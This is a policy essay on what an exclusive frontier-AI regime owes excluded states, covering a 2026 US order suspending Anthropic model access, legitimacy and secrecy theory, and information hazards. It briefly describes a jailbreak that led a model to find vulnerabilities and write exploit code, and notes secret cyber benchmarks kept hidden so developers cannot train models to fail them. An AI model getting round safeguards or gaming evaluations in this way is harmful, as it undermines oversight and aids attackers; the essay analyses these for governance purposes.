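# What an exclusive AI regime can tell excluded states without spreading dangerous capabilities

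## What is an exclusive AI regime, and whom does it shut out?

An exclusive AI regime is an arrangement under which some states may develop or use the most capable artificial intelligence and others may not. The argument for one is that a system that can find holes in the software of a bank or a power grid is safer if few states have it. An excluded state is affected by the restrictions but, unlike the regime's members, has no say in the decisions behind them and no access to the secrets that members keep.

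A state is excluded, in the sense used here, when other states make a rule that binds or burdens it and keep the grounds for that rule to themselves. Lacking a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) does not by itself make a state excluded. Most countries have never built one, and nobody had to forbid them.

### Compute, weights and evaluations

Building a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, or "compute". Engineers measure it in chips, in the electric power a data centre draws, or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2. Another jump of that size, which he thinks possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of top-end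 chips and five gigawatts of power, roughly the demand of a city of a million people. Regulators like to measure compute because they can see it in advance, whereas a model's abilities often become clear only after its developer has trained or even released it.

Training an AI model produces a large file of numbers, called the model weights, and whoever has the file can run the model. According to an analysis in the journal Just Security, they can also remove its restrictions, adapt it for malicious ends, or study it to build a rival. A customer who uses the model over the internet can do much less, because they get only its outputs, subject to any filters the developer has added. But a determined user might still extract controlled information, such as code for missile guidance. A regime that wants to contain a model therefore has to protect the weights from theft and decide who may log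 in.

Evidence that a model is dangerous comes largely from capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, including harmful things. Evaluators might give a model some software and record how many flaws it finds and whether it can write code to exploit them. They also look for "jailbreaks", which are ways of prompting the model that get around the developer's safeguards. Companies run these tests themselves, as do government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce.

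### A refusal on two levels

Suppose a country's cyber agency asks the regime's members for a model that is good at finding flaws in power grid software, so that it can repair its own grid before somebody attacks it. The members refuse because the same model could plan the attack. The agency asks how they know. Their evidence comes from test reports, but they refuse to share those too, because the reports describe the flaws, the prompts that led the model to find them, and the working attack code.

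The members refuse to give this government the model or show it the evidence, saying that both are too dangerous to share. Both refusals may be honest. The evidence may well be proliferation-sensitive, meaning that it would materially help someone acquire the dangerous capability. But refusing also helps the members keep a commercial and military lead, and the agency cannot tell an honest refusal from a self-serving one.

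No AI treaty of this kind exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed draft discussed below, concedes that the political will for its own version is missing. Partial forms do exist, and nearly all of them are acts of the United States government.

### The American order of June 2026

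On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two models built on the same system. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The company was thus already deciding who could use the less restricted model before any government stepped in.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter invoked national security authorities and ordered the company to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed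 the letter came from the Commerce Department. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The letter did not describe the danger specifically. Anthropic gathered that the government had learned of a jailbreak, but on the day of the order Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the jailbreak exposed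 only what was already widely available. But Anthropic has an obvious interest in this finding, and an outside government could not check it against what Washington believed.

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a chosen group. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts that group at over 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. The letter of that day did not mention Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases.

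Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to the approved US organisations and was still negotiating with the government over access for the remaining Glasswing partners, including the international ones. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

For eighteen days, one state claimed the right to decide who in the world could use two models. The order made no exception for allies. It treated the British staff of Britain's AI Security Institute like any other foreign nationals, even though the institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The regime was still limited, because it governed access to a commercial product, sorted people by nationality, and did nothing to stop another country from training its own model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary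 from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes the order as moving the question of access from open politics into national security. The commentary also points to an executive order from ten days earlier that gives the US government first sight of new models above a classified threshold.

### "Trusted partners" and the months since

The order came three days before the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) wealthy democracies met at Evian-les-Bains in France. Several delegations raised the matter with the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner, according to diplomatic sources cited in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. One source said that the "trusted partners" could be countries or companies. On the last day, President Macron said he expected progress within weeks on broadening access, according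 to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* for Reuters.

It matters a good deal to an outside state whether the partners are countries or companies. A scheme for partner countries would enlarge the membership, while one for partner companies would let a foreign bank or grid operator use a model, but its government would learn nothing about why others could not have it. The phrase has since become the name of a White House programme that lets companies use the most advanced models before public release, as described in The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

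Britain's experience in the autumn shows how quickly even a close ally can lose the chance to test new models before release. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only, without first letting the AI Security Institute test it. This was the first time the company had left the institute out, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and it had given no reason when the article appeared. The institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but by 25 September *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) was relaying reports that neither company would submit its next models.

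The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, as relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Developers may now share models with the institute again, but they are not required to. Two days later, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models, and that outsiders could not be sure whether the framework bars sharing them with foreign governments.

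In November the United States extended the restrictions to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from evading export controls by renting advanced American chips in third countries. *New AI Export Controls* (2026), a summary by the law firm Dechert, adds that the rule took effect on 19 November and also widened licensing requirements for advanced computing equipment bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government thinks such goods are more likely to be diverted. These five are excluded states in an ordinary sense, because a foreign government has judged them a risk and tightened licensing for exports to them. Indonesian or Brazilian officials who wanted to contest that judgment would first need to know its basis.

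### The nuclear model

People who design a more permanent arrangement tend to start from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. The treaty is meant to halt proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to states or groups that did not have it, and it sorts its parties into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are the five that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state and promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. The five promise not to pass these weapons on or help others to make them. In return, the rest keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty requires only the non-nuclear-weapon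 states to accept safeguards, the accounting checks and visits by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that they are not diverting material to weapons.

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons have to prove things to the states that have them, whereas states shut out of an AI regime would be asking its members for proof.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement adapts Article III of the treaty, which forbids parties to export nuclear material or processing equipment to states that are not under IAEA safeguards. A new International AI Agency would write safeguards for frontier AI and audit compliance. Participating countries would refuse to sell large quantities of state-of-the-art chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. Belfield thinks a small group of countries could make this work because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies,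 all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Buyers also couldn't get around the controls by stockpiling, because each generation of chips becomes outdated within a few years at most.

The chip agreement would be more lenient than the NPT in one respect. The NPT's 1967 cut-off permanently fixed the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, whereas a state that came into compliance with the chip agreement could start buying chips again. This route back may be less open than it sounds, since Belfield expects the agency to consist of US allies without China. He admits that critics will say the agreement creates an unfair divide, as they have said of the NPT, and that large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it. He replies that American export controls already affect the whole world market and are not going away, so an agreement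 with a route back in would improve on them. The November rule supports his forecast that the controls will remain. His reply is weaker as an answer to the complaint of unfairness, because it will satisfy only those who have already accepted the controls.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, have drafted a far more drastic agreement. It would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would start the agreement and form its first Executive Council. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a twentieth of what GPT-4 used, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip,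 outside a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban some kinds of AI research.

States that did not sign would come under growing pressure. Scher and colleagues hope that most would join because they understood the risk or wanted security and access to AI infrastructure. For those that held out, they list export controls, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt a project that was heading for superintelligence. They argue that a partial halt would only delay superintelligence. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and a pact between the two powers without global enforcement might hold for a couple of years before the next contender arrived.

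The training ceiling would apply to everyone, so on paper no state would keep a capability that it denied to others. Some states would still be excluded from decisions and information. Scher and colleagues deliberately keep the council small so that few parties need to agree to change the rules, and a country could sign and comply without having a vote on the level of the ceiling. Much information would be shared, but mainly for the benefit of those verifying compliance. Coalition governments would trace chips through mandatory reports, supply-chain records, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the hardware. The draft makes special provision for the United States and China to verify compliance independently. Scher and colleagues list the risk of verification leaking sensitive information among the plan's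 drawbacks, but that risk is between governments that have already agreed to admit each other's inspectors.

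## What should excluded states be told, and why?

A government that has lost access to a frontier model may want an explanation for different reasons. It may doubt that the model is dangerous, suspect that the members break their own rules, fear an attack on its hospitals, or think that the members simply want to keep a profitable technology at home. Each worry calls for different information, and members who hear only a general demand for "transparency" will overestimate how much they would have to disclose.

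### Four questions an excluded state may ask

To judge whether the danger is real, a government needs to know what harm the members fear, what the model did in tests, and how much of that models anyone can use could already do. The comparison can matter more than the test result. For example, Anthropic claimed that much smaller models could reproduce the exploit behind the June access order.

Foreign governments had little of this in June. The jailbreak is only one possible explanation, and the cause is "hotly debated", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. Some people blame Anthropic for giving a South Korean telecoms firm access to a powerful version without first asking the White House. Others see it as part of a dispute that began when the company tried to limit the Pentagon's use of its technology. *Sovereign by necessity?*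 (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points to reports that the trigger was the kind of ability Anthropic had described in a preview model, which found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. A foreign government would respond differently to each explanation. A developer can block a jailbreak, but a model that can break into every major browser makes a long programme of repairs necessary. A dispute between a company and the Pentagon doesn't endanger anyone abroad.

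Outsiders can judge whether the members obey their own limits mostly from counts and dates. If the members have promised to train nothing above a certain size, or to give a model only to defenders, outsiders need to know how much compute they used, how many users they admitted, what exceptions they made and who checked. Some of this is already public in the United States, where six companies have signed an accord on internal safety controls with the Trump administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they agreed on 3 December. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. Each is also to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can therefore ask on 1 January whether a company has hired its auditor,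 but the list gives no date for publishing the auditor's findings.

A state that faces a hazard itself needs a warning that covers which products have the flaw, how serious it is and what to do about it. At the same December meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies bearing on cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That wording does not rule out a threat that is immediate for a few old systems, or one that becomes widespread in five years. A foreign finance ministry would want to know which encryption methods to retire first, and it could retire them without seeing the mathematics of the attack.

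The United States has a domestic scheme for such warnings. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a clearinghouse in which the government, AI companies and infrastructure operators look for software vulnerabilities, confirm them and distribute patches. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools. It does not provide for warning foreign governments, although software makers will presumably give many of the patches to their foreign users.

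Excluded states may also suspect that the members are keeping the benefits for themselves. The useful evidence is who has access, whom the members refused, and on what criteria. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, objects that the American government has published no criteria for joining its list of approved organisations, and she calls this an industrial policy without accountability. A list full of grid operators and hospitals would support the claim that access is restricted for security, while a list full of software firms with foreign competitors would support the suspicion. Publishing the list would not teach anyone how to find flaws, but it would show thieves which organisations they might steal access from.

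Answering these questions does not obviously require giving excluded states the model weights. With the weights, a state could run any test it liked, which would settle the question of danger better than any report, but it would also have the model, ending the restriction. Supervised use of the running model would provide much of the same evidence. Training methods would be less useful, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. A ban on certain kinds of research, such as Scher and colleagues propose, may be an exception, since somebody would have to look at the methods to enforce it. Even then, an excluded state would need only the inspector's finding that nobody had broken the ban.

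### The argument from legitimacy

A state may need information and still have no claim to it. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane offer a well-developed argument for such a claim, with bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN Security Council in mind. They define a legitimate institution as one with the right to rule. Its officials are justified in making rules and penalizing disobedience, and those subject to the rules have a moral reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even when they think a particular rule is mistaken.

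Buchanan and Keohane do not think state consent is enough to create this right. Many consenting governments are tyrannies, and weak democracies often have little practical choice but to join. So they also look at what the institution does. It must not persistently violate basic human rights. It must provide benefits people could not otherwise get, and its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do significantly better. It must also have integrity, meaning its conduct does not depart grossly from its own procedures and stated goals.

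Insiders hold the evidence that outsiders need to apply these tests, so Buchanan and Keohane propose judging an institution partly by how it responds to questions. Outsiders may struggle to discover whether officials have broken their own rules, but they can easily see when officials won't answer questions about them. If officials keep refusing, outsiders may presume that the institution is illegitimate, just as someone buying a used car is entitled to conclude that something is wrong with it if the seller won't let a mechanic examine it.

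The information also has to reach people outside the regime. Buchanan and Keohane observe that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable to its biggest donors, which does not ensure that it considers the interests of the people its rules affect. An exclusive AI regime could have the same fault if its members audited one another thoroughly but told everyone else nothing. Buchanan and Keohane want officials to justify their most consequential policies in public, and information to reach people who may dispute the standards as well as those who already enforce them.

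The excluded state's questions fit these tests quite well. If the danger is imaginary, the regime provides no benefit to weigh against the burdens it imposes. If the members exceed their own limits, or promise to share benefits and then keep the benefits for themselves, they lack integrity. Buchanan and Keohane give the similar case of a WTO that claims to bring the gains of trade to all its members while its policies consistently shut out the weaker ones.

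A duty to warn is harder to derive. Buchanan and Keohane caution against "duty dumping", their term for assigning a duty to an institution merely because it has the means and nobody else is acting. That objection might excuse a regime that just happened to know of a flaw in a foreign hospital's software from having to warn anyone. But an exclusive regime has also denied the hospital's government the tool it could have used to find the flaw, so its members have a responsibility that a bystander would not.

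The more authority the members claim, the more of the argument applies. The June order was addressed to an American company, and although foreign users lost a service, Washington did not tell their governments to do anything. A state that declines to sell a product owes foreigners fewer reasons than one that tells them what they may build. The coalition that Scher and colleagues describe would do the latter, since it would limit training everywhere and disrupt projects that broke the limit. It would claim a right to rule in the full sense and so would owe the fullest explanation.

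The used-car comparison also has a weakness. The buyer can draw a conclusion from the seller's refusal because an honest seller loses nothing by letting the mechanic look. If any mechanic who opened the bonnet could copy the engine and use it to build a weapon, honest sellers would refuse too, and the buyer would learn very little from a refusal. The same applies when a regime refuses to release working attack code. But much of what an excluded state wants doesn't carry that risk. An honest regime could name the office that makes the decisions, or say how many applications it refused, and lose almost nothing, so a refusal to release that kind of information is still suspicious.

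Buchanan and Keohane also rely on outsiders who collect their own evidence. They argue that officials behave better when they know that many campaigners and experts each hold part of the evidence and might combine it at any time. This works for pollution, which anyone with instruments can measure, but less well for a model that nobody outside the regime may use.

The members also have a selfish reason to explain themselves, because a government that thinks they are exaggerating can turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download, and so help spread the capabilities the regime wants to contain. Woodward and Rogoyski advise "dependent states", in practice every state except the United States and China, to hedge with such models. They describe a joint British and American assessment of one of them, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated attack on a corporate network,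 Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so in six or seven.

### The security-first reply

Defenders of secrecy can answer that when a capability could cut power to cities, preventing its spread matters more than anyone's right to an explanation. This holds for the excluded states too, because their cities are also at risk. Members who stay silent now can still explain later, but they can't take back an attack technique once they have released it.

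Buchanan and Keohane leave some room for this reply. They defend a "very strong but rebuttable presumption of transparency" on the ground that deeper public discussion can correct the harm done by too much transparency. Discussion may correct that harm in trade negotiations, but it cannot retrieve attack code from the people who copied it. They also accept that an institution could fail one or two of their tests and still be legitimate if no feasible alternative existed, the situation without it were grim enough, and there were reason to believe that it had the resources and the will to correct its failings. A regime that was actually preventing a catastrophe could claim that exception.

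There is also a practical argument for saying nothing. Silence is easy to maintain, whereas a partial account invites demands for the rest. If the members say that a model found flaws in power grid software, the excluded state will ask which software. If they name the software, it will ask where the flaw is. Each answer helps an attacker a little more than the last, and once the members have answered two questions, refusing to answer the third looks like concealment. Some elected members of the UN Security Council objected in this way in December 2002, when they received an edited copy of Iraq's weapons declaration.

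A duty to prevent catastrophe can outrank a duty to explain only where the two conflict. The case for withholding technical evidence of how an attack works is persuasive because they do conflict there, but often there is no conflict. An attacker learns nothing about a power grid from the name of the official who restricted a model or the date the restriction will be reviewed, so the duty to prevent catastrophe is no reason to withhold either.

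The reply is also circular. The members justify their silence by how great the danger is, but the excluded state is asking whether the danger is great, and only the members have the evidence. They may be right, but an outsider who took their word for it would have to accept the same argument from every government that made it, including those that were lying. Buchanan and Keohane's exception is of limited help here because of its last condition. A regime that wants credit for intending to correct its secrecy needs to say when and how it will do so.

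Silence does not prevent the demands that follow a partial account. The delegations that pressed Washington about access at the G7 summit had been told almost nothing. The members would do better to announce beforehand which kinds of question they will refuse and why, because a refusal under a known rule is much less likely to look like an improvised cover-up.

### When "dangerous" is a convenient word

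Members of the regime may be dishonest as well as mistaken. An official who can withhold dangerous information will be tempted to call a report dangerous because it embarrasses the government or would help a foreign competitor. Companies, by contrast, can have an incentive to exaggerate danger. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that AI developers, who need enormous investment, have promoted their models partly by announcing how dangerous they might be. Excluded states may therefore hear too much about doubtful dangers while real ones are kept from them.

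In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson examines this problem within a single democracy. Some policies that citizens want work only if officials keep part of them secret, but citizens can't hold officials to account for what they can't see. Thompson argues that officials must justify the secrecy itself in public. They may keep a policy's content secret if there is second-order publicity, which is openness about what kinds of things are secret, who keeps them secret and under which rules. For example, drivers don't know which cars are unmarked police cars, but they can know that the police use them and who authorised it, and they can campaign to end the practice.

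In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the legal scholar David Pozen classifies secrets by how well hidden they are. A secret is deep when a small group of similar officials conceals even the fact that it is concealing something, and shallow when the public knows it is missing a particular piece of information. Most secrets fall in between, depending on how many people know that the secret exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. Outsiders must know that a secret exists before they can guess at its content, ask a court or parliament to look into it, or bargain over it.

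Both ideas were made for citizens and their own government. A foreign state is in a weaker position because it cannot vote the officials out or, as a rule, call them before its parliament. It can still protest, bargain, or decide whether to cooperate, but to do any of these, it needs to know at least what the rule is.

### Executive Order 14409

The American order of June 2026 involves several levels of secrecy. Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process that tests what AI models can do in cyberattacks and determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, makes the designation after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give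 the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help select those partners. The section does not authorise compulsory licensing.

The order expressly classifies only the benchmarking process. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified too, and that the government will share it with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not classify the framework, and policymakers expected to see it. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete but would not disclose what it contained. An official said that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, staff reviewed the framework with invited companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported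 that there was no plan to publish it. It was still unpublished in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared, and in October, when Conner listed his open questions.

The benchmarking process does fairly well by Thompson's standard. Anyone can read in the Federal Register that a secret test exists, that it concerns cyber capabilities and that the NSA's director decides the outcome. There is an obvious security reason to keep the test's tasks secret, since a developer who knew them could train a model to fail. Because a foreign government knows who decides, it can argue that an intelligence agency is the wrong judge.

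The official mentioned no harm that publishing the framework would cause, and the explanation given would apply equally to any unclassified document. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) could not tell whether the administration had national security reasons, wanted to avoid outside comment, or had some other motive. By Thompson's standard, that uncertainty is a failure even if the undisclosed reason is good.

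The framework stayed secret for less than a day, because people briefed at the meetings described it to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, leaves out open models, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Foreign governments thus received a partial account from anonymous sources.

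The most basic fact kept from foreign governments may be whether the framework contains anything about them. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government can qualify as a trusted partner, and nobody outside can rule out the ban on foreign sharing that Conner raised. Everyone knows that a threshold exists and that its value is secret, but a British official does not know whether there is a rule about Britain.

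The evidence does not show that the administration wrote the rules to protect the largest firms, but people who have not seen the rules cannot rule this out, and a foreign competitor has even less to go on than a small American one. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the framework published. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that smaller developers fear customers will prefer "government-approved" models. But she also notes that the exclusion of open models could help companies that are trying to catch up, since they would face fewer regulatory obstacles. Forlini's sources say that some smaller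 companies attended the August meeting.

The government has also cut back on publishing its test results. In June, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the centre had a new name and had stopped publishing its research, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Yet in July the centre and Britain's AI Security Institute had jointly published the assessment of Kimi K3. An innocent explanation is that Moonshot was about to release the weights anyway, so secrecy would have protected nothing. Still, an excluded state will notice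 that the American government published a detailed account of a Chinese model's capabilities during a pause on reports about model reviews.

### Publishing the threshold

De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release and that some technical detail should stay classified, but she objects to hiding the rule along with the tests. She points out that the US government has for decades published its export control thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption or performance figures for computing hardware, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Exporters could work out their obligations without learning how officials judged the risk. She proposes that the government likewise publish the kinds of automated cyber capability that trigger a review and keep the test tasks secret.

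The precedent is good evidence that a government can separate a rule from the methods behind it. But AI is harder to measure than encryption. An exporter can read a key length off the product, while a model's ability to break into a network has to be tested, and two tests may give different results. De Mooy allows for a public measure based on compute, and cites thresholds of 10^26 operations in American proposals and 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act. She warns that developers can keep a training run just under a threshold, and that further training that uses little compute can make a model more capable without crossing it. She would therefore use the threshold as a screen, so that developers know whether to expect a review, and rely on further tests to judge danger. Even a crude screen would be useful to an excluded state if it were published, because the state could see whether the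 members applied it to their own companies.

She also proposes procedural rules. Reviews should have a time limit, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. Developers should receive written reasons and be able to appeal. Each year the government should publish how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. When it restricts a model, it should promptly disclose the restriction and the basis for it. Officials who fail to report should have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and repeated failures should send the whole scheme back to the legislature.

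De Mooy wrote in August 2026 with developers, customers and Congress in mind. Woodward and Rogoyski, writing in the same month, take a perspective from abroad. They divide the world into producer states, which host the frontier developers, and dependent states, and they observe that a producer can withdraw access within days, regardless of alliances. They want dependent states to negotiate guarantees of access. A guarantee offers little protection if the producer can suspend it without ever having to state its reasons, so producer states would need to publish the criteria for a restriction and the process for imposing and lifting one. Publishing these would do little harm to their security but would take away some of their freedom of action, because others could notice when a government restricted a model for reasons outside its published criteria.

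An excluded state could not tell from published criteria alone whether officials had applied them truthfully. Suppose Washington had announced in May that it would suspend any model whose safeguards a user could bypass to produce working attack code. In June, a foreign government would have known what kind of danger had prompted the suspension, which office had decided on it, and how long it might last. It could also have asked why other models that could do the same remained on sale. But Washington said the jailbreak was serious and Anthropic said it was not, and the foreign government would still have had only their word to go on.

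Annual figures have a similar limit. A report that the government reviewed twelve models and restricted two does not show whether those were the right two, or whether the government left out any others. Second-order publicity depends on officials to list the kinds of things they keep secret, and outsiders cannot tell from the list whether it is complete. A hospital also cannot learn from a published rule which of its computers to repair. Identifying those computers, or proving that a particular danger is real, requires someone to disclose or examine the evidence itself.

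## How can information spread a dangerous capability?

Evidence that a model is dangerous can range from a single sentence to the model itself, and the risk of disclosing it depends on what a reader could then do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information, and describes several types. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, because a well-prepared reader can work out the details alone. An attention hazard comes from drawing notice to something already public, which helps an adversary choose which of many possible ways of doing harm to study.

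### Weights, recipes and pointers

The most direct way to spread a capability is to hand over the model weights, which are a data hazard. A thief who copied the weights of Mythos 5 would need chips to run the model but would not have to train anything. Nuclear secrets were less complete, because someone who stole a bomb blueprint still had to build the factories. Winston Churchill told the House of Commons in November 1945 that the Americans should guard their production methods, which they had developed at enormous expense, and that passing these on would not be "an affair of scientists or diplomats sending over formulas" (Shapin 2021, *Loose Talk*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy).

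Training methods are also a data hazard, but fewer people can use them. In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a Chinese company explained how it had taught a language model to reason. It took a model it already had, gave it problems whose answers a computer could check, and had it write 16 answers to each. A program scored every answer for being correct and in the right format. The training algorithm then compared each score *r* with the others in its group:

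*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Each round made answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. Over 10,400 rounds, the model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Anyone can read the method, but using it requires a strong starting model, a great many chips, and practical skill that papers tend to leave out. Bostrom's "template hazard" covers part of that skill, since a competitor can also copy a firm's processes and how it organises its work.

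A pointer reveals less than a recipe, because it shows only which direction proved fruitful. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced a model called o1 and stated that its results kept improving with more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and more time to think before answering. The announcement did not include the algorithm, but a rival laboratory could see where to use its chips. An exclusive regime would also create pointers if it published a detailed list of banned research, because the list would show what its experts thought most likely to work.

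Silence can also reveal that a capability is worth pursuing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American, British and German scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear science. He concluded that they had secret programmes and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. Bostrom likewise warns that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. This limits how specific second-order publicity can be. A regime that lists cyber capabilities among its secrets reveals little, because everyone already knows that AI can find software flaws, but listing a particular training technique could reveal a lot.

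Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. Who falls in that zone depends on what is disclosed. Model weights mainly help groups that cannot afford to train a model. Code helps less skilled people, because experts could write it themselves after reading the paper. An original insight helps strong laboratories that would not quite have reached it on their own.

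### Proof that it can be done

Just knowing that something is possible can help an imitator. Before 1945, many Allied and German scientists thought that a fission weapon was impossible or would take too many resources to build in wartime. The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 showed that they were wrong, and in Shapin's view this gave away the biggest secret. Six days later, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official history of the bomb project, which soon appeared in Russian. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949.

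Those four years do not measure the effect of the proof alone. Stalin had approved a bomb project in 1942, and the spy Klaus Fuchs later gave it extensive design information. Hiroshima mainly raised the project's priority. Soviet wartime planners had ranked the uranium bomb behind radar and the protection of ships from mines, but after the bombing the Politburo took control of the project and set up a special committee to run it.

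OpenAI's o1 was a similar demonstration. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, the company's earlier model GPT-4o had solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74%. OpenAI let the public use a preview version but hid the model's raw reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. On 20 November 2024, ten weeks after the announcement, DeepSeek put its own reasoning model online and let users read its reasoning. DeepSeek claimed to match the o1 preview on two mathematics tests, according to The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China*. In January 2025 it published the training method and weights of the full R1, under a licence that allowed others to train new models on R1's outputs, as *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes. By December 2025 it was claiming to match OpenAI's GPT-5 on several reasoning tests, according to Bloomberg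 Government's *DeepSeek Debuts New AI Models to Rival Google and OpenAI* (2025).

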